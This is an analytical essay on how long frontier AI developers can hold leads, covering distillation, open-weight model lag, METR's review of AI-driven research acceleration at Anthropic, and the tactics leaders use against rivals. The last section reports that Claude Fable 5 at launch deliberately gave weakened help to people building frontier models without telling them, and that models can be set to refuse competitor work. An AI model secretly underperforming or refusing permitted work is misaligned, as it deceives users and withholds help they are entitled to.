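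Competition limits how much weaker a developer's released model can be than its best internal one. If the developer depends on sales, the gap can be roughly as large as its lead over the next-best seller. Suppose OpenAI's best internal model is eight months ahead of anything its rivals sell. OpenAI can release a model seven months behind its best and still have the strongest product on the market. If its lead is only two months, a model seven months behind its best would be worse than what rivals offer, and customers would leave.

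Whitfill's argument is strongest when several developers are close together, because none of them can afford to sell a much weaker model. It weakens once one developer is far ahead. If that developer got ahead by other means, such as buying more chips, it could hold back enough to stop followers from using its work to catch up. This defence would fail if someone stole the internal model.

### Distillation and the defences against it

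To distil a model, a follower sends it a great many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets expert examples for the price of access to the model, instead of paying people to write them or using computing power on trial and error. It can copy only what appears in the answers, and its own model must be large and well trained enough to learn from them.

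Kimi K3 is the best-known recent case. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and was the largest open model up to then. Mowshowitz thinks its size explains many of its gains, and notes that its early score on one broad index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He also argues that Moonshot would have distilled Claude even if it helped only a little, so the distillation is poor evidence of how much K3 gained from it. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who also thought that distillation alone could not account for K3's performance. Lambert thinks the emphasis on distillation overlooks the training environments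 that followers buy.

Developers' terms of use forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Developers also hide the full chain of thought, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. They close accounts that appear to be collecting training data in bulk. A stricter defence is the staged access that Leicht expects.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well these defences work, because only the developers know how much copying they have stopped, and even they can't tell how much a rival gained from what got through. Raschka's figures are an indirect test. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when its weights came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, was 64. If the defences had cut followers off from something essential, the lag should have grown.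 Among the leading Chinese models it hasn't, though it might have shrunk further without the defences.

Mythos Preview is a better test case because very few people outside Anthropic could query it. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on a test of attacking part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so Zhipu roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test less than five months after Anthropic announced it, and about half a year after Anthropic's staff began to use it widely. Zhipu may have distilled other models, and attacking browsers is only one ability, but the result suggests that keeping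 a model private doesn't stop rivals from building something similar.

People disagree about what this means for the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made the question pointless. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, accept that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", but say the restriction gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities first. Both can be right, since a temporary lead can still be useful.

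### How far behind rivals are now

The leading companies have similar scores on public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives results on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests covering coding, science, factual knowledge and office work, among other things. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 when it came out on 9 November 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Gemini 4 Carbon had been first only days before.

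Fable 5.2 got its 65 at the "max" setting, which lets the model use the most computing. At that setting it took an average of 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of about 13 minutes for comparable models, and cost $26.54 per task. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 still led at max, but that the leading models were all tied at 62 at a more reasonable setting. The ranking also depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent and Fable 5.2 51.4 per cent on a benchmark of business workflows, whereas Fable 5.2 led on a benchmark of long coding tasks.

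Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka measured the gap with a different index from the same firm, one that keeps a common scale over time. Each open model's lag is the number of days between when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high and when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

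The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, also looks back to find when closed models had reached the same level. It uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Closed models had reached the level of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 compared better with closed models on the browser test, where it nearly matched Mythos Preview, and this difference is a good reason not to rely on that test alone.

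Since late 2024, open models have mostly been months behind the best closed models, but the lag has not shrunk steadily towards zero. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023, until July 2024, but DeepSeek matched GPT-4o within a year of its release. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put it at four months for January to May 2026. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

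Some people have expected the gap to reach zero. In June 2026 Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, measured it in much the same way and predicted that open models would reach the frontier on 3 December. That day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a September report from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla observes that the gap reopens with each release cycle, and Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of task possible.

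### What the gap figures leave out

All these figures compare released models, so they miss any lead that a company keeps internal. For example, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as Fable 5, Ergo reached that level about 280 days after Anthropic's staff had it, compared with 175 days after the public did. Amazon presumably also used Ergo internally before releasing it, which would shorten the lag, but it has not given a date.

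The error grows when leaders become more secretive. If a leader stopped releasing models and its closed rivals did the same, open models would soon catch up with the last public closed model, and the measured lag would fall to zero, even if the leader's private models were improving faster than ever. If developers are holding back more than before, then a shrinking gap between released models is not good evidence that leads leak away.

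As with the release gap, a lag in months is a poor guide to the gap in ability. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points ahead of Ergo and 31 points behind Fable 5.2, yet the gaps in time are similar. Kimi K3.1 Pro lags the closed frontier by 93 days, and Ergo lags it by 84 days more. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that Chinese models were fewer months behind than before "but the months are denser now".

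Public benchmarks probably also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A developer can train for a test whose questions or format it knows, and a follower that wants attention has good reason to do so. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight whose data are private.

Estimates for the same model can therefore differ widely. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* said the gap with the best American models had fallen to "zero months". By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. The newsletter relied largely on K3's benchmark scores, whereas Mowshowitz allowed for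 weaker performance in practical use.

These lags also come mostly from years when AI did little of the research. They are decent evidence of how fast rivals learn from a leader, but not of whether rivals will keep up when the leader's private model does much of the research.

### Two proofs on the same day

Results from unreleased models give a rare view of the gap between developers' internal models. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own within hours. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the best-known open question about the limits of computing. Valiant's problem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers in almost the same way as the determinant. Computers can find determinants quickly, and the proofs show that no comparably efficient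 method using additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs of the 47-year-old conjecture that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, according to the Chinese journalist Zhang (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Zhang reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the companies worked independently and that both published versions a computer can check. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof.

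This is some evidence that the two companies' best models are close in ability. If Anthropic's private models had been half a year ahead, OpenAI would probably not have had its own proof ready that day. A few hours is also very little time to read a rival's proof, devise a different one and write it in a form a computer can check.

This is still only one case, and publication dates can make discoveries look closer together than they were. Anthropic may have had its proof for weeks, and if OpenAI already had one too, it had a strong reason to publish as soon as Anthropic did. A proof is also only a rough measure of ability, since a model that can barely prove a theorem and one that can prove it easily produce the same result.

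Simultaneous results attract attention, but nobody keeps a tally of the problems that only one company solved. On 24 November OpenAI published nine more mathematical papers, according to Root.cz, including a proof of exactly how fast computers can multiply large matrices in principle, a question open since 1969. Anthropic had settled the Riemann hypothesis. A fair comparison would need both companies to try the same problems at the same time and report their failures.

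## How much the best models speed up their own developer

The two views first disagree about how much a developer's AI speeds up its own research, which people have only begun to measure. A good model speeds up research at every company that can use it, including rivals that rent it. A developer's head start is only the extra speed it gets from a model that rivals can't yet use, and D in the lead equation stands for this extra speed. Almost all the evidence so far is about the total speed-up at one company, Anthropic, which let outside evaluators examine its internal records.

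### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit, funded by donations, that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They added that they would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

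METR's evaluators saw far more than outsiders usually do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reproduces their list, which includes the scores of unreleased models on internal tests, historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, headcount, computing power, counts of code, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that agents had done on their own. The evaluators also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models for this assessment. It relied instead on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

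The part of the estimate that readers can follow uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also includes tests that are not public. The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method uses each model's successes and failures to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is, and puts all the models on one scale. METR plotted the models' scores over time, dating unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could start working with them, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Since that month they have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

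This growth rate covers a whole series of models and doesn't isolate the effect of any one. The three newest, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted users on 9 November, alongside the more restricted Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz explains that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and the "internal model" in its system card appears to be Model 4. So when customers got Fable 5.2, Anthropic already had a stronger model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability.

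In the system card for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that were not yet on sale. With its internal models included, Anthropic now says that a change of slope fits its scores better than the one-time jump it had reported before. The feedback loop predicts a lasting rise in speed, whereas a single jump would give a company a temporary advantage. The public models alone still leave room to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old speed.

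The cause of the change in slope is less certain. METR is confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026, but that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told the evaluators that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the size of AI's contribution. AI may have contributed little to the jump that began the new trend. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that in April Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people who had made the advances.

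### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how hard its benchmark tasks are, which gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. METR's judgement of "about two" therefore depends on the interviews and internal data as well as the index.

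Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case part of the later rise is only a correction. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide. When Mythos Preview appeared, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to narrowly ahead of them, and argued that the break in Anthropic's trend therefore didn't show a break in the industry's. Mowshowitz answered that Claude still had its usual weaknesses on the index, so the fair comparison was still with earlier Claude models.

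This disagreement matters more than the exact figure for judging whether a lead will last. A company that moves faster because it is catching up will slow down once it has caught up, but one that moves faster because of its own AI may not. Anthropic passed its competitors on some rankings in 2026, which is consistent with both explanations.

The index also covers only tasks that someone can grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on evidence from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could finish with 80 per cent reliability in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts had implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. METR accepts that its focus on verifiable tasks and an unusually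 slow period for Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 may both exaggerate the acceleration. It also lists reasons its figure may be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

The baseline also complicates the figure. Anthropic's staff were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so a doubling relative to that period differs from a twofold research speed-up, which is measured against research without AI. If AI already made research 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period, for example, a further factor of 1.8 from AI would bring the research speed-up to about 2.2.

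### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold back further progress. It said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

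Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse his reasoning, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

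McCandlish's two reasons both support redacting the details, so we can't tell from the redactions which mattered more. The redactions show that Anthropic thinks the details would be useful to competitors. In the lead equation, knowledge of how to get a research speed-up from a model is one of the things that leak to rivals, and keeping it secret lowers m. But a company would probably call such data sensitive even if its methods were much like everyone else's. METR saw enough to judge Anthropic's pace, but not to compare it with what OpenAI or Google were getting from their own models.

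METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is one of the conclusions that readers can't check, and the evaluators said they were not confident in it. They changed their understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times as more information came in.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model can reach it by fully automating the research or, far more easily, by doubling the company's pace of progress. Anthropic's statements about the second condition changed over three months.

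In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. A private version, which METR read, was less firm. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but said the company's overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July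 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic now estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that using the model inside the company did not double its overall pace of research. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic couldn't know this. The company had repeated the calculation 100 times and got two or more in 32 of them, and METR had just published a range that reached three. Mowshowitz argues that if the limit is two, an estimate this close to it and this uncertain doesn't rule out that the company has crossed it, and that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met.

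Anthropic's reading can be defended, because the threshold concerns the acceleration that AI causes, and 1.88 is the acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.88, as METR guesses for the acceleration it measured, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times. The same adjustment gives just over two at the top of Anthropic's interval and 2.6 at METR's upper figure of three. This makes it more likely that Anthropic was below the threshold, but it doesn't justify confidence, since the 80 per cent is a guess. The baseline problem also works against Anthropic, because the old pace already included some AI help.

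A day later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, but on different grounds. The policy applies where the company can "observe or expect" the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Mowshowitz agreed that future models would qualify but maintained that the current one already did.

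For the system card, METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic released. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the release to stay below two, but offers no evidence beyond the difference between the versions, which ordinary changes late in training could also have caused. Whatever the cause, even vetted customers got a model that was worse at AI research than one Anthropic already had.

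Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the figure would be distorted if they misjudged how much AI contributed. If the share measures effort, Amdahl's law implies that research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly. Most of any doubling in speed would therefore have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with early signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon.

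### Why more code is not as much more progress

Some reported speedups are much larger than twofold, but most of them measure the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, finds that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, this increase implies under every standard economic model that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa stresses that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

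The weak point is the assumption about the value of a line of code. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of a company's code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. An engineer may now write a tool to save ten minutes, or a fourth version of a chart, that would not have been worth writing when it took an afternoon, and all of this code adds to the line count.

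Two 2026 studies of software developers suggest that AI can greatly increase coding output while adding little to what users get. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before, so the extra code was not obviously faulty. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

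For an AI developer, the equivalent of a finished release is a better model. Neither study looked at AI research, where less of the gain in code could be lost before it produces results, because a team can run many more experiments without releasing anything, or more could be lost, because most experiments fail. Still, Anthropic's own numbers also show a loss, with eight times the code accompanying about twice the progress.

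Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher still. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, Anthropic employees said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, objecting to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and pointing to its earlier research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their productivity.

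Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain, proposes a test for such claims. If the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely. People who answer a poll probably think of the tasks they now hand to AI, many of which they would have done more simply or skipped without it.

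### Computing power and the choice of experiments

Even a true twelvefold gain for each researcher would not make a company's research twelve times as fast, because experiments need chips as well as people. Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If C stays the same, four times the labour makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, and twelve times the labour makes it 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. The exponents are estimates, but under this formula a large gain in people's productivity can produce only a modest gain in the pace of progress.

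Tadepalli concludes from this that AI accounts for less than 50 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent. A company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing power, and Tadepalli doesn't credit AI with the gain from those extra chips. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research chips to match, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have made progress only 1.46 times as fast, which is a little under half of the gain. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the chips that train a finished model are only some of those a developer uses for research.

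If more than half of Anthropic's acceleration came from spending more on experiments, that part would not give it a durable lead, because a rival with enough money can also buy chips.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in ability in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. He compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, which gives some of the figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored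 127 and 149. Developers made models far more able after pretraining, without a better base model.

If algorithms matter this much, and AI is getting better at finding them, a company can speed up without a larger training run. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chips still limit how many new algorithms a company can test.

A company could get round this limit if its model chose more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this ability, a form of research taste, by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks in which it had to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The same separate coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The standard was the best human attempt at each task, from a group of 24 experts. Opus 5.5 used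 computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, and models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is the strongest evidence against treating computing power as a firm limit. In Greenblatt's formula, using chips 2.3 times as efficiently is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many, which would speed up progress by about 45 per cent if the result held for all research. That is a big assumption, because eight tasks are few and choosing good experiments within a task is easier than deciding which problem a team should spend half a year on. Opus 5.5 had been on general sale since September, so the gain was available to Anthropic's customers too.

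### What an unreleased model adds

Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster research goes with a developer's unreleased model than with the best model its rivals can use. METR's doubling combines the help Anthropic got from all its models, released or not. That figure would be the same whether rivals got nearly as much help from their own models or hardly any.

In the earlier illustration of the lead equation, a leader working at 1.9 times the unaided pace settled 4 months ahead of rivals working at 1.5 times. METR's work gives some support for a leader's pace near 1.9 times, but the lead also depends on the rivals' pace. It would settle at 1 month if they worked at 1.8 times the unaided pace, and at 7 months if they worked at 1.2 times. No outsider has assessed another frontier developer the way METR assessed Anthropic.

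How much a rival loses when a developer withholds a model depends on what other models the rival can use. OpenAI and Google have unreleased models of their own, so they lose little when Anthropic withholds one, provided theirs are about as good. A start-up that relies on rented or open-weight models loses the full difference between the withheld model and the best one it can rent or download.

Some evidence hints at the size of the extra gain. In the October polls, Anthropic staff put their productivity with the best internal model at about twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast. But staff had also learned to use AI better in those months, so the gain may not all come from the newer model. The figures also come from the polls that METR distrusts.

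The trend in *TasteVal* gives a second rough figure. If efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months, a company whose internal model is three months ahead can get twice as much out of its research chips, which makes its pace about 37 per cent faster under the same formula. This assumes that the trend continues, that it holds for unreleased models, and that rivals have nothing better than the public model. Even so, both calculations suggest that a few months' lead could matter a good deal, though neither supports a several-fold difference in pace.

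A direct test would not be hard to design. Anthropic could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams using Model 4 or Fable 5.2, give both groups the same computing power, and compare how much they achieved. But a developer has little reason to publish the result, because a large difference would alarm regulators and competitors, and a small one would weaken the company's case to investors that its models help it stay ahead.

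The best natural experiment so far is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for fifteen weeks before any model of its class went on public sale. If exclusive use had sped up Anthropic's research much more than its rivals', the company's lead should have held or grown. But in October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that by holding Mythos back the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Amodei may have meant the lead in the market, and he had reason to present the delay as a sacrifice. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's research when the period began. That share was many times larger by the autumn of 2026, so exclusive use of a model then could have a stronger effect.

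## How a leading developer could hold rivals back

A developer can widen its lead by slowing its rivals as well as by speeding itself up. In the lead equation, D is the leader's research speed-up minus the rival's, so D grows by 0.1 whether the rival drops from 1.5 to 1.4 times the unaided pace or the leader rises from 1.9 to 2.0 times.

A leading developer that sells access to its models can hold rivals back by releasing the models late, forbidding customers to build competing models with them, or making them refuse that kind of work. It can also reserve the strongest version for partners it picks, or use that version in products that compete with its customers'. Anthropic has done each of these to some degree. It went furthest in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. At launch, the model gave deliberately weakened help to people building frontier models, and Anthropic didn't tell them.

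As with a withheld model, how much a rival loses depends on its best substitute. If the leader's model would have let the rival work at 1.6 times its unaided pace and the substitute allows 1.5 times, the rival loses a tenth of its unaided pace.

### Late release

Delaying a model's release needs no enforcement, because nobody can rent, test or distil a model that isn't on sale. The drawback is that the developer turns away every customer, though only a few are rivals.

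By the *TasteVal* trend, a company whose internal model is three months ahead might do research about 37 per cent faster than a rival that has only the public model, but rivals often have something better. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Astra scored 42.8 per cent to Fable 5.1's 32.4 on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming work, and 68.1 per cent to 52.6 on a test of scientific research. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back until the winter, a rival that could rent Astra would have lost little.

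A delay hurts rivals more when the leading developers all hold back at once, because rivals then have only older public models and open-weight ones. In November, employees told Axios that their companies might reserve future models for internal use, which would come close to this. Two companies can make that decision separately, for reasons of safety or cost, and the effect on everyone else is the same as if they had coordinated.

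### Non-compete terms

A non-compete term is a clause in a model's terms of use that forbids using the model to build competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the development of competing AI models, according to its programming guide *Refusals and fallback*. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a post by the blogger mkotlikov, says the consumer terms are broader and forbid using Claude to build competing products, while a separate usage policy bans distillation. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's Gemini API terms contain a similar ban.

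A developer can close the account of a customer it catches breaking such a clause, and it could sue, but violations are hard to detect. A question about training code looks much the same from a student, a bank or a rival, and a rival can buy access through a reseller or its employees' personal accounts. Large companies with lawyers and reputations tend to comply, so the clause mostly restrains the rivals least inclined to break it. Anthropic gave this as a reason for enforcing its terms through software, which also stops "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

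The clause also gives the developer a lot of discretion. Anthropic sells coding tools, design software, security scanning and office assistants, so many of its customers make something that competes with one of its products. It doesn't want to lose most of these customers, and it can choose when to object.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking the terms by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI had little to lose because it had its own frontier models, and the cut-off came too late to affect the launch of GPT-5 the following week.

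Anthropic's data retention gives customers that compete with it another reason to be careful. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' cloud services. It promised to use this data only for safety, not for training, and said it would log all human access. A rival that used Fable 5 for its research would still have a month of its questions stored on a competitor's servers. Anthropic has planned a system for Fable 5.2 that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure, which would remove much of this worry.

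### Project Glasswing and tiered access

Under tiered access, a developer gives vetted users more of a model's capability than the general public gets. The main example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Its launch partners in April 2026 included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

Glasswing's partners included Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors in frontier models, so Anthropic evidently did not design the programme to keep the model away from rivals altogether. But partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Google could use it to look for flaws in its browser but not to help train the next Gemini, so for AI research, partners were in the same position as outsiders.

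Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models in stages, moving gradually from choosing partners to taking applications. On 9 June 2026 it offered everyone who had Mythos Preview an upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes those users as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said it would add partners in consultation with the US government and promised a separate programme for biologists. In September life-science researchers could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic planned to give access through its Cyber Verification Program soon. By 9 November organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*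 (2026). Applicants to the cyber programme describe their security work, prove their identity and attest to security controls that depend on the level of access they want. Independent researchers can apply too, but only for the defensive level.

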